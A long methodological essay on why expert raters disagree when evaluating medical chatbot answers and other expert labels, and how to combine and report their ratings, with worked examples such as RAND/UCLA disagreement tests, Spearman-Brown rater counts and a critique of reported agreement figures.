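### Which disputes sleep experts resolved

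The online study is the largest on why some expert disagreements remain after discussion. Its 36 sleep technologists worked in 12 panels of three. Each panel classified every 30-second window of one patient's night of sleep as one of five stages. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%).

The panel members then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. For each one they had to choose a stage, cite a rule from the classification guidelines and state how far the recording met its conditions. They could also read earlier reviewers' reasons. After three rounds, one per member, they had resolved 2,876 disputes (63%), leaving 1,667. More time might have resolved some of those, because the first reviewer never had a chance to respond to the other two.

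Schaekermann and colleagues tested what predicted an initial dispute and what predicted that it would persist. In this table, which converts some of their results into odds ratios, 1 means no difference and 2 means double the odds:

| Predictor | A dispute arising | A dispute persisting |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members differed in experience | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Only some had switched on a frequency filter | 1.7 | 2.3 |
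| Only some had adjusted the height of the signal on screen | 1.2 | No clear effect |
| Only some held the main professional credential | No clear effect | 0.4 |
| The patient had Parkinson's disease | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| The signal was more complex than usual | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Only some cited slow brain waves as a reason | Not tested | 167 |

Complex signals produced more disputes, but experts resolved those disputes more easily. This would make sense if experts often overlooked something in a complex signal and accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Disputes over what the recording showed, particularly whether it contained slow waves, were much harder to resolve.

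But the figure of 167 is partly circular. Slow waves define deep sleep, so experts who still disagree about whether a patient was in deep sleep will cite different evidence. The results for experience, credentials and Parkinson's disease are also less certain than they look. Each panel saw only one patient, so these factors varied across just 12 panels, but the analysis treated thousands of windows as independent data points.

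### Classifying disputes in law and medicine

*From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu et al., 2023) developed a list of causes of disagreement with two experts in human rights law. The experts read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human rights convention that an applicant accused the state of violating, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the text supporting their prediction. Their highlights agreed poorly, with a mean kappa of 0.24 across 76 case-article pairs.

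The list has two main branches. Causes in the material include genuine ambiguity, unclear writing and missing context. Causes in the annotator include careless errors, personal judgement and changes of view over time. The researchers couldn't observe most of these directly, so they tested measurable stand-ins, such as the number of paragraphs for unclear writing.

Missing context had the clearest effect. The experts' mean kappa was 0.09 when the court's database had left out a secondary allegation and 0.15 when the article was the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 for the other pairs. The researchers found incomplete database entries for about a quarter of the cases they checked, and corrected them before the experts began. The lower agreement on omitted allegations may therefore be because secondary allegations are harder to judge, or because the experts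 needed to know which allegations were secondary.

The paper also reports the surprising result that the experts' highlights agreed more when the experts predicted different outcomes. But according to its description of the method, the group with higher agreement is the one in which the experts made the same prediction, which isn't surprising.

For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of oncologists 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The oncologists agreed on 326. A senior haematologist settled another 143 and sorted them into categories:

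| Category | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The two answers were interchangeable | 56 | 39.2% |
| One contained an error that wouldn't affect treatment | 52 | 36.4% |
| The answers had different implications for treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| The question or the evidence was ambiguous | 10 | 7.0% |
| Only one oncologist answered | 8 | 5.6% |
| Both were right but gave different amounts of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

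In 61 of the 143 disputes (43%), both oncologists were right and differed only in wording or detail. Ratings on a 5-point scale can't show this kind of false disagreement unless raters also describe the faults they found. This figure depends on one person's judgement, because only the haematologist, who had also drafted the questions, classified the experts' disputes. A second doctor checked a sample of the haematologist's similar classifications of the AI system's errors and agreed fairly well (kappa 0.67).

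These categories mostly describe how much a dispute matters rather than why it arose. An error that wouldn't affect treatment could come from an overlooked document or a misread question, and those need different remedies. Anyone following up disputed ratings should therefore record the cause of each dispute separately from its importance.

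## Combining ratings that disagree

Following up on a disputed item often reduces the disagreement between raters without eliminating it, and most studies have too many items to follow up on every one. A benchmark or release decision still needs a result, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the ratings.

### Seven rules applied to one panel

The table below applies seven rules to the raters' first scores for the ibuprofen answer, then to the scores they gave after reading about the drug interaction. Suppose an answer counts as safe if it scores at least 3.

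| Rule | First scores: 4, 4, 5, 1, 2 | Later scores: 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Median | 4 | 2 |
| Majority | Safe, 3 to 2 | Unsafe, 4 to 1 |
| Worst score | 1 | 1 |
| Adjudicated score | None yet | 2 |
| One score for each professional standard | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2 |
| Full distribution | One 1, one 2, two 4s, one 5 | One 1, three 2s, one 3 |

The adjudicated score here is the median of the later scores. The rule below it separates the kidney specialist, who applied a stricter standard, from the other four raters and takes the median of those four raters' scores.

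The first scores combine to anything from 1 to 4, depending on the rule used. Finding the missed hazard mattered more here than choosing the right rule, because every rule that produces a verdict from the later scores classifies the answer as unsafe.

The mean works best when the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent in their own scoring. If raters share a view and each strays from it at random, their errors partly cancel, and the mean can be closer to the shared view than any single score, even if no rater gave that number. Leniency also does little harm when the same raters score every AI system, because it shifts all the systems' means by about the same amount. But the mean treats every step of the scale as equally large, so a fall from 2 to 1 counts the same as a fall from 5 to 4. It also lets raters who missed a hazard dilute the scores of those who saw it.

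The median protects against recording errors because one rater who reads the scale backwards can't move it far. For the same reason, a lone expert can't move it far either. With the first scores, the median would have been 4 no matter what score the kidney specialist gave.

A majority vote works when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. It fails on hazards that few raters notice. It also hides the margin, so an answer that passes 3 to 2 looks the same as one that passes 5 to 0.

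Taking the worst score makes sense if a low score probably reflects a hazard that the other raters overlooked. But it also lets one false alarm or one harsh rater decide the result. Adding raters can only lower the worst score, so answers checked by more people tend to look more dangerous.

Adjudication assumes that a dispute has an answer the raters, or someone senior, will recognise, so it suits disputes caused by missed hazards, misread terms and recording faults. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* used a common procedure for photographs of the eye. Three retina specialists labelled each image alone, then reconsidered the disputed images after seeing one another's labels, and a senior ophthalmologist settled any remaining disputes. This gives every image a label, but where the specialists still disagreed, the label is one person's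 opinion.

Separate scores for each professional standard are appropriate when there is evidence that differences in the raters' standards caused the gap. With the first scores, separate scoring would have presented the kidney specialist's 1 and everyone else's 4 as a clash of standards, when the gap was mostly due to a missed hazard. If only one rater holds a standard, the score for that standard also reflects that rater's own habits and mistakes.

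Keeping the full distribution of ratings is the safest choice when nobody knows why the raters disagree, because anyone can combine the ratings by another rule later. However, it doesn't produce a single rating, and a small panel gives a poor estimate of what the whole profession thinks. If two of five raters call an answer unsafe, the share of all such experts who would agree could be from about 5% to 85%.

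Teams vary widely in how they resolve disagreements between raters. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets for testing AI systems that read eye images. Where graders disagreed, some teams used a majority vote, some held discussions, some passed the image round until everyone agreed, and some asked a senior clinician. The review found no stated number of graders for about a third of the datasets.

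### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Researchers at RAND and UCLA developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method in the 1980s to decide when a medical procedure is worth doing. It combines the panel's median rating with a formal test for disagreement, and it doesn't require the panel to agree.

Each panellist rates an action from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harm far outweighs the expected benefit, and a 9 means the reverse. Scores of 1 to 3 count as "inappropriate", 4 to 6 as "uncertain" and 7 to 9 as "appropriate". The panellists first rate alone. They then meet, see how the whole panel scored each action, discuss the differences and rate again. The median of the second scores determines the action's category, unless those scores count as disagreement under the panel's test, in which case the action is classed as uncertain.

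The test starts from the 30th and 70th percentiles of the scores, which mark off roughly the middle 40% of the panel:

interpercentile range = 70th percentile − 30th percentile

centre = (30th percentile + 70th percentile) ÷ 2

asymmetry index = distance between the centre and 5

threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry index

The panel disagrees if the interpercentile range is larger than the threshold.

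Suppose nine doctors rate whether a chatbot should give the ibuprofen user a dose with a clear warning about the kidneys. Their scores, in order, are 2, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The 30th percentile is 3 and the 70th is 7, so the range is 4. The centre of that range is 5, the asymmetry index is 0 and the threshold is 2.35. The range exceeds the threshold, so the panel disagrees, and the action counts as uncertain even though its median of 7 falls in the appropriate band.

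Suppose the scores are 4, 5, 5, 5, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9. The percentiles are 5 and 9, so the range is again 4. But the centre is now 7, which makes the asymmetry index 2 and the threshold 5.35. The range is below the threshold, so the panel passes the disagreement test, and its median of 8 makes the action appropriate.

The adjustment for symmetry explains the difference. In the first panel, some doctors think the action does more harm than good and others think the opposite. In the second, no doctor thinks the harm clearly outweighs the good, and they differ mainly over how good the action is. When both percentiles are whole numbers, a range of 3 never counts as disagreement and a range of 5 always does. A range of 4 counts unless the percentiles are 1 and 5 or 5 and 9.

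Some panels narrowly miss consensus. In *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method*, the ratings of 28 panellists had a median of 2 and percentiles of 2 and 6. The range of 4 just exceeded the threshold of 3.85, so the panel had no consensus.

An older version of the test counts scores. According to *Definitions of measurement of agreement for different panel sizes*, a panel of eight to ten disagrees if at least three members score in the 1 to 3 band and at least three in the 7 to 9 band. The first ibuprofen panel, with four low scores and five high ones, also disagrees by this test. The second has no low scores, so it doesn't count as disagreeing. It doesn't count as agreeing either, because agreement allows at most two scores outside the median's band and this panel has four.

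The method suits decisions where "we don't know" must be a possible answer. Its main weakness is that "uncertain" covers two different situations. Nine doctors who all give a 5 think the benefits and harms are about equal, while most of the first ibuprofen panel hold firm and opposite views. Anyone who sees only the category can't know which situation it describes.

### How NOHARM adapted the method

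The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* uses the same scale to judge medical advice from AI systems. Twenty-nine physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

The scale also measures the severity of errors. Recommending an action scored 1 or omitting one scored 9 is a severe error. Recommending a 2 or omitting an 8 is a moderate error, and recommending a 3 or omitting a 7 is a mild one. Severe, moderate and mild errors have weights of 24, 8 and 1.

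*First, do NOHARM* reports that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of actions, but its definition of agreement is generous. Three scores count as agreeing if the highest is no more than two points above the lowest, so any three scores in the appropriate band agree. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though one physician thinks leaving the action out would be a mild error and another thinks it would be a severe one, which carries 24 times the weight. Under a stricter definition, where at most one physician differs and only by one point, they agreed on 84% of actions. That definition still counts 8, 8 and 9 as agreement, although a score of 8 means that leaving the action out would be a moderate error and a 9 means it would be a severe one.

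The 95.5% also covers only the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate, and leaves out the uncertain ones, which tend to include the widest disputes. If three physicians score an action 2, 5 and 8, the median is 5, so a panel that categorises by its median would call the action uncertain and exclude it from the figure. Uncertain actions still affect an AI system's overall score, at a third of the weight of a mild error. The 95.5% is therefore good evidence that the physicians seldom put a clearly good or bad action on opposite sides of the scale, but weaker evidence of how well they agreed on severity or on the uncertain actions.

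The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise lowers it by one level. This is nearly the opposite of a worst-score rule, and the stated reason for it is that judgements of severe harm are noisy. The rule guards against one alarmist rater, but unanimity is hard to reach. If each physician independently has an 80% chance of rating an error severe, all three will do so only 51% of the time. The published rates of severe error, which reached 24.6% of cases for the worst model, are therefore conservative in this respect, because they exclude hazards that only one specialist recognised as severe.

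### How many raters make an average stable

The averaging formula from the section on measuring disagreement is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. Rearranged, it gives the number of raters an average needs to reach a chosen reliability:

raters needed = target × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − target))

Here r is the reliability of one rater. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, r for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 across all criteria. Raising the reliability of the combined rating to 0.75 takes 0.75 × 0.731 ÷ (0.269 × 0.25) = 8.2 raters, which rounds up to nine psychiatrists. On the criterion about boundaries and disclaimers, where r was only 0.087, it takes 32.

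| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 9 | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 32 |
| 0.269 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 3 |

The figure of 32 raters is rough. The interval for the boundaries coefficient runs from 0.051 to 0.123, which corresponds to 56 to 22 raters, and all the data behind it come from the same three people. Thirty-two psychiatrists would have to give 11,520 ratings on this one criterion, compared with the 1,080 the study collected.

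These rater counts are for getting a stable score on each answer. Comparing two chatbots over several hundred answers takes fewer raters per answer, because much of the case-specific disagreement cancels out across answers. The formula also assumes that the new raters resemble the old ones and that their errors are unrelated. If every rater overlooks the same drug interaction, the average will still be wrong, even though it is very stable.

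### Stable averages of opposed standards

Suppose a chatbot's answer refers the user to a doctor but doesn't state that the chatbot isn't a professional. Half of all psychiatrists think that statement is required and give the answer a 2. The other half think the referral is enough and give it a 4. The mean of a large panel will be close to 3. With 32 raters, its standard error is only about 0.18 points, even though no psychiatrist believes the answer deserves a 3.

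When one group of raters gives a 2 and the other gives a 4, the mean reflects the make-up of the panel. If three quarters of the raters belonged to the stricter group, it would be 2.5. The median doesn't solve this, because on a nearly evenly split panel with an odd number of raters, it will be 2 or 4 depending on which group has one more member.

The psychiatrists also disagreed on the boundaries criterion, where two averaged above 3.5, the third averaged about 2, and the overall mean was 3.16. Jafari and colleagues object that such a mean reflects nobody's clinical judgement, and that averaging is a policy choice which people mistake for neutral arithmetic. The objection is sound when raters hold opposed standards, but it does not apply to every average. When raters share a standard but score inconsistently, their mean often matches none of their scores either, yet it is still the best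 estimate of what they think.

### The case against adjudication

Jafari and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. One is that the psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. Conformity is a real danger, and the sleep technologist who seemed to give way to two colleagues is an example. But practising on sample answers is different from going back over actual disputes, because a session held before the scoring can't reveal which hazards each rater will later miss. The study also didn't try adjudication, so the doubt about whether it would have helped is a prediction.

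They also argue that the experts disagreed because their clinical philosophies differed, so adjudication would require one expert to abandon theirs. This is persuasive where philosophies did cause the disagreement. Even then, the expert could follow the evaluation's rule without agreeing with it, like the litigator in the eviction example, and the researchers could record the dissent.

Their last reason is that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer for discussion to uncover. One of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." That seems right about warmth and how far a chatbot should go in giving advice, but it is much less convincing about whether two drugs interact or whether an answer contains a statement that it came from an AI.

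Jafari and colleagues suggest calculating reliability for each criterion instead of seeking consensus on all of them. They would average the scores where reliability is adequate, and elsewhere keep them separate and label each with the rater's declared outlook. But reliability is a poor basis for deciding whether to average, because a low coefficient doesn't show why the raters disagreed. In their own data, correctness and empathy have the same single-rater coefficient, 0.204, yet raters could probably settle some disputes about correctness by looking up the answer.

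The strongest practical objection to keeping every label is that a company still has to decide whether to release a chatbot. If the researchers hand over three sets of scores, whoever makes that decision will combine them, perhaps without saying how. Jafari and colleagues recommend that a system behave more conservatively, or pass the case to a human, where experts disagree. That is also a rule for combining ratings, and it isn't neutral, because it overrules the psychiatrist who worried that safe but cold answers drive people away.

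### What discussion changed in chest X-rays

On the other hand, discussion can correct errors, as it did when the retina specialists accepted signs of disease that only one of them had seen at first. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested how much the method of settling disputes matters. They gave about 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals to two groups of American radiologists. Three radiologists from each group looked for six findings on each image, first alone and then in up to two rounds of anonymous online discussion within their group.

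This made it possible to check whether two panels using the same rule would arrive at the same labels. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between one reader from each group, and then between the two panels under three rules:

| Finding | One reader | Majority | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
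| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

No rule was best for every finding, and the cause of the disagreement explains much of the pattern. Radiologists disagreed about fractures because some missed a subtle break, which they generally accepted once a colleague pointed it out. Counting a fracture if any reader saw one therefore worked as well as discussion and took no extra work. Everyone could see the hazy areas but disagreed about what to call them. For these, the any-reader rule was no better than a single reader, and discussion was no better than a vote. Discussion helped most with fluid in the lungs, where radiologists had to decide how much fluid was enough to count.

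Discussion also changed the labels. In one of the two groups, the number of positive images fell by 6% for fluid in the lungs and rose by 8% to 66% for the other findings. An AI system that correctly spots subtle fractures would score lower against the majority's labels than against the labels after discussion.

Duggan and colleagues describe one case where discussion worked well. Most of a panel had called a heart normal, but the dissenting reader measured its width against the chest and convinced them otherwise. In another case, the two panels discussed the same possible collapsed lung and reached opposite answers. Either panel alone would have presented its answer as settled. Alpha here measures only whether the panels match, so two panels that miss the same nodule count as agreeing.

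A simple alternative, which the study didn't test, is to keep the count of readers who saw each finding. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the single-reader column predicts an alpha between the two panels' counts of 0.40 for nodules, 0.47 for fluid and 0.76 for fractures, each slightly above the best rule in the table. This estimate assumes that the two groups of radiologists were alike. A count also doesn't correct misses, so a real fracture that only one of three readers found would still have a count of one.

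### Scoring against uncertain labels

Researchers can also carry the disagreement through to the final result. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, which studied AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had listed the possible conditions for each case in order of likelihood. Earlier work had turned these lists into one correct answer by giving each condition a weight of 1 for first place, a half for second and so on, and adding up the weights.

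In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Haemangioma ranks narrowly higher when their ratings are combined because more of them put it first. One AI system's top three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. Both systems are scored as right if haemangioma is treated as the single correct answer.

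Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 answer keys consistent with what the dermatologists had written, and scored the systems against all of them. In the melanoma case, the first system was right under 70% of the keys with one statistical model and 52% with another. The second system was right under at least 99%. Over the whole test set, a system's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on the key, and scoring against the usual single key typically overestimated it.

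How far the answer keys vary depends on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. They also discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and little of it to mistakes. If that is typical, more discussion would have settled few of these cases without producing confident labels that the photographs don't support.

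A simpler version would suit rating scales. Researchers could randomly redraw the raters for each answer many times, recalculate the benchmark each time, and check whether the chatbots' ranking changes. This would show when a narrow lead depends on which raters were on the panel, but it would not help with a hazard that every rater missed.

### Leaving out a rater

Excluding a rater is also an aggregation decision, because it gives the rater's scores a weight of zero. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, six medical experts each marked 200 AI answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect, including 15 control items that all six received. One expert's marks on the control items differed from everyone else's, so the researchers excluded that expert, which removed 184 of the 927 usable marks on the other items.

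The Fleiss' kappa of 0.921 between experts covers only the remaining five. Removing the person who disagrees most nearly always raises an agreement coefficient, so the figure describes how well five selected experts agreed on 15 items and does not estimate how well another expert would agree with them.

The study handled its review of disputes between experts and AI graders better, publishing those results both with and without the outlier, which accounted for 28 of the 71 disputes analysed. Some disputes involved answers that fitted the question as worded but not the official answer key, which could happen because the researchers had turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Excluding the outlier reduced the share of these disputes from 28% to 16%.

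Subtracting one set of figures from the other shows that 13 of the outlier's 28 disputes were of this kind, and that the outlier had accepted the answer in 12 of them. The senior physician who reviewed the disputes also considered these answers valid readings of the question. So in many of the disputed cases, the outlier seems to have judged answers by the question, while the AI graders judged them by the key. This means some of the discarded marks came from a defensible reading of the task, though it doesn't show that the outlier's exclusion was wrong, since that was based on the control items.

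## What the evaluation report should say

Two teams could collect identical ratings of the ibuprofen answer and publish opposite verdicts if one used the majority view and the other used the worst score. Readers can judge the verdict only if the report describes the raters, their disagreement and the rule that combined their scores.

### What to include

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
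|---|---|
| Who the raters were, with their specialties, experience and employers | A panel of surgeons may all overlook a kidney risk, and colleagues may share habits that outsiders don't |
| How many people scored each item | "Five experts took part" could mean that only one of them scored each answer |
| The briefing, with any practice rounds and feedback | Coached raters may agree more than other experts would |
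| The rubric, word for word | Readers can check whether "harm" includes missing warnings and which end of the scale is good |
| Agreement before any discussion | Agreement afterwards may come from persuasion or conformity |
| Agreement on each criterion | Raters may agree closely on accuracy and hardly at all on harm |
| The spread on high-stakes items | One dangerous answer makes little difference to an average over hundreds |
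| The aggregation rule and when the researchers chose it | Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can choose the result |
| Results under other reasonable rules | Readers can see whether the verdict depends on the rule |
| The disputed items, with the raters' reasons | Readers can check a named danger but not a bare score |
| The raw ratings, where researchers can release them | Other people can find mistakes and try other methods |

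Raw ratings are much more useful if each rater has a code that stays the same across the dataset. HealthBench's codes let Borgohain and Mariathas estimate how lenient the physicians were, though they had to guess their specialties. On a small panel, a specialty can identify a person, so researchers should get the raters' consent before releasing it. If the prompts must stay private, researchers can still release the scores with codes for the item, criterion and rater.

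### Two agreement figures from one study

In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, An, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 25 questions to four chatbots in English and Traditional Chinese. Two family doctors, two oncologists and a nurse rated the 200 answers, plus 50 more that one chatbot gave with an improved prompt. Agreement was 0.27 on clinical utility and 0.94 on safety. A single overall figure, such as the average of about 0.6, would not describe agreement on either criterion.

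The two separate figures measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians agree far better about safety than about usefulness. The 0.27 for clinical utility is an intraclass correlation among the five panel members, who each scored alone on a 5-point scale. For safety, the panel discussed each answer and gave one joint verdict, safe or unsafe. The 0.94 is a kappa between those joint verdicts and the verdicts of one outside researcher, who applied the same safety rules without knowing the panel's decisions and matched 248 of the panel's 250 verdicts.

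The 0.94 is good evidence that someone else can apply the panel's safety rules and get the same results. But the panel members never scored safety separately, so nobody knows how much they disagreed before the discussion.

The 0.27 is also hard to interpret because An and colleagues don't state whether it applies to one rater or to the mean of five. If it applies to one rater, the averaging formula gives a reliability of 0.65 for the panel's mean. If it applies to the mean, one rater's reliability is 0.07. The 95% interval is wide too, from 0.02 to 0.47.

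An and colleagues interpret the 0.27 as substantial disagreement, but it may be so low partly because the scores barely varied. For the highest-scoring chatbot, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the panel average was exactly 4.0 for at least half of the English answers and exactly 4.2 for at least half of the Chinese answers. Averages this uniform suggest that each rater gave many answers nearly the same score. The average gap between raters, in scale points, would show whether they typically differed by half a point or by two points.

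The utility criterion also combined several requirements. To earn a 5, an answer needed correct facts, a clear safety warning where appropriate, and advice that fitted Hong Kong's health system. Two raters could agree on all three and still disagree about how much to deduct for a missing local referral. An and colleagues recommend that future studies measure these qualities separately.

### What reporting guidelines cover

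The 15-item *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) is based on guidelines that Kottner and colleagues proposed in 2011. For studies of chatbots that give health advice, the CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, published a checklist with 12 items and 39 subitems. Together they cover much of the table above, but neither is enough alone:

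| Information | GRRAS | CHART |
|---|---|---|
| Number and background of the raters | Yes | Yes |
| Whether raters scored independently | Yes | No |
| Whether raters knew which chatbot they were scoring | Blinding in general | Yes |
| Agreement between raters | Yes, with its uncertainty | No |
| Study protocol | No | Yes |
| Data | Detailed results, if possible | Where to find the data |
| Aggregation rule | Not by name | Not by name |
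| Reasons for disputes | No | No |

A study can complete the CHART checklist without measuring whether its raters agreed. An and colleagues followed CHART but added their reliability figures only while revising the paper. They acknowledge that checking the panel's safety verdicts afterwards is weaker than having two people score safety independently from the start.

Reliability studies may often be added late. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* reports that most are part of a larger project, whose practical limits can prevent researchers from collecting enough data. It recommends settling basic questions beforehand, such as which population the raters represent and whether anyone will score items twice.

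Published studies often leave out basic information. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* assessed 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for research on language models in healthcare. Many gave incomplete information about their data or left out details of their prompts, and few shared their code. Of the eight studies covered in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, only one mentioned a guideline for this kind of research, and none published its prompts in full. In radiology, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* describes reporting as inconsistent and highly variable.

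These reviews cover reporting in general, so they don't show how often studies omit agreement between raters. The closest evidence comes from law, where Nagl found no reliability figure for the human grades in seven of 19 evaluations.

None of the reviews covers system cards, the documents that AI developers publish about new models, so the reviews can't show whether developers do any better. CHART is meant for research studies, and a developer can publish a system card without following it. But a safety claim based on expert ratings needs the same supporting information wherever it appears, especially if people use the claim to decide whether a model is safe to release.

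### Two entries for the ibuprofen answer

Here are two ways to report the ibuprofen answer from the worked example. This entry hides the disagreement:

> **Ibuprofen with blood pressure medicines.** Five experienced clinicians gave this answer an average safety score of 3.2 out of 5, so it passed (the pass mark was 3). Reviewers found the dose correct and the wording clear, though some thought the answer could say more about interactions. Agreement across the study was good (ICC 0.81).

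This one shows it:

> **Ibuprofen with blood pressure medicines.** Five clinicians scored the answer's safety as 4, 4, 5, 1 and 2. The kidney specialist and pharmacist noted that the answer doesn't warn of sudden kidney injury. The other three had missed this danger and later lowered their scores, which changed the five scores to 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2. The answer fails because the new median of 2 is below the pass mark of 3.

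Both entries are 56 words long. Every statement in the first could be true, but "could say more about interactions" makes a dangerous omission sound like a lack of detail. Its agreement figure covers the whole study rather than this answer, and may apply only to the panel's average.

The second entry names the danger, so a reader can look it up. It leaves out the kidney specialist's stricter standard and the scores for the two described patients, which can go in the data file. The report also needs to state, once for the whole study, that the researchers decided beforehand to use the median of the second scores. Otherwise a reader could suspect they picked the rule to make the chatbot fail.

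### Wording for each cause

The wording should match what the researchers found out about the dispute:

| Cause | Example of wording |
|---|---|
| Recording fault | "Rater B opened the wrong file. We replaced the score and kept the original in the data file." |
| Missed hazard | "Two of five raters named the kidney risk. The other three lowered their scores after reading about it." |
| Missing context | "The prompt doesn't state whether the user takes insulin. Both raters give the answer a 5 for a healthy adult and a 2 for someone on insulin." |
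| Term read differently | "One lawyer counted omissions as inaccuracies and another didn't. They agreed once we defined the term." |
| Leniency difference | "Rater C scores about a point above the panel on nearly every answer, including this one." |
| Within-rater inconsistency | "On hidden repeats, raters often changed their own scores by as much as they differ here." |
| Differing professional standards | "The raters agree on the facts and the rubric's meaning. They disagree on whether a chatbot must ask about kidney disease before giving a dose." |
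| Cause not established | "Scores ranged from 1 to 5. We didn't ask for reasons, so we don't know why they differ." |

"Cause not established" will be the right label for most disputes in studies that never followed up with the raters. Calling the criterion "subjective" implies that the raters hold different standards, when some of them may have missed a drug interaction. If raters gave reasons but nobody rescored the answer, a more accurate wording is "the reasons suggest a missed hazard, but we did not test this".

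### Claims that high disagreement rules out

When a panel splits on an answer, the report should give the count, such as "three of five raters considered it safe". Writing "experts consider it safe" would be inaccurate, even if most of them do. An average score of 3.2 from a split panel also doesn't justify calling the answer "moderately safe". If single-rater reliability is low across the study, the report can't claim that another expert would give similar scores.

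Some claims can hold even when raters disagree a lot. If the same raters scored every chatbot on several hundred answers, one chatbot may be clearly better on average even though the raters often disagreed about single answers. A warning can also be correct when only a few raters raised it, because whether ibuprofen is dangerous with the user's other medicines doesn't depend on how many raters thought of it.

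Small gaps between chatbots need more caution. In the Hong Kong study, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.99 for clinical utility in English and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 3.91. Each average comes from 125 ratings, so the gap is only about ten points in total. It would have disappeared if one of the five raters had scored Gemini 0.4 points lower on average.

The gap was statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.03), but the test compared the panel's average scores on each question. It accounts for chance in which questions the researchers asked, but not in which experts they recruited. Every rater scored both chatbots, so general leniency cancels out, but one or two raters may have happened to prefer Gemini's style of answer. An and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the rankings, given the low agreement.

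The order also depends on the criterion and the language. The panel judged two of Gemini's 25 English answers unsafe and none of DeepSeek's, but in Chinese it judged five of DeepSeek's unsafe and none of Gemini's. Evaluators could fairly summarize the English results by saying that the two chatbots had similar utility scores and that this panel slightly preferred Gemini. To check any narrow lead quickly, they can leave out each rater in turn and see whether the order changes.

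A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that chatbots are equally safe. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* tested five chatbots on questions about bacterial vaginosis. It found no overall difference in safety, but every chatbot gave some unsafe or potentially misleading content. The paper rightly states that its results don't establish stable rankings or equivalent safety.

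Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting AI models' results separately for cases on which experts agreed and cases on which they split. A model that scores highest only on the split cases may only match one group of experts' views. Reporting the results this way is useful, but with two raters per case, many cases will be misclassified by chance.

### When an AI grader is "as good as experts"

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, a set of medical benchmarks, used a jury of three AI models as the grader. To check it, they had clinicians score 56 of the same answers, with at least two clinicians for each. The table gives the intraclass correlation with clinicians' scores for the jury, for two automatic measures of similarity to a reference text, and for other clinicians:

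| Compared with clinicians | All 56 answers | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI jury | 0.474 | 0.305 | 0.625 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.441 | 0.250 | 0.668 |
| Overlap of wording (ROUGE-L) | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.343 |
| Other clinicians | 0.426 | 0.458 | 0.520 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other, and that it is a valid substitute for them. The evidence is weak. The jury's agreement score was 0.05 higher than the clinicians', and its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes, the jury scored lower than both the clinicians and a count of overlapping words. BERTScore also scored slightly higher than the clinicians overall, although it only measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text.

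The comparison also favours the jury, because averages are more reliable than individual ratings. Bedi and colleagues compared the average of the three AI models with the average of the clinicians, but they compared clinicians with each other individually.

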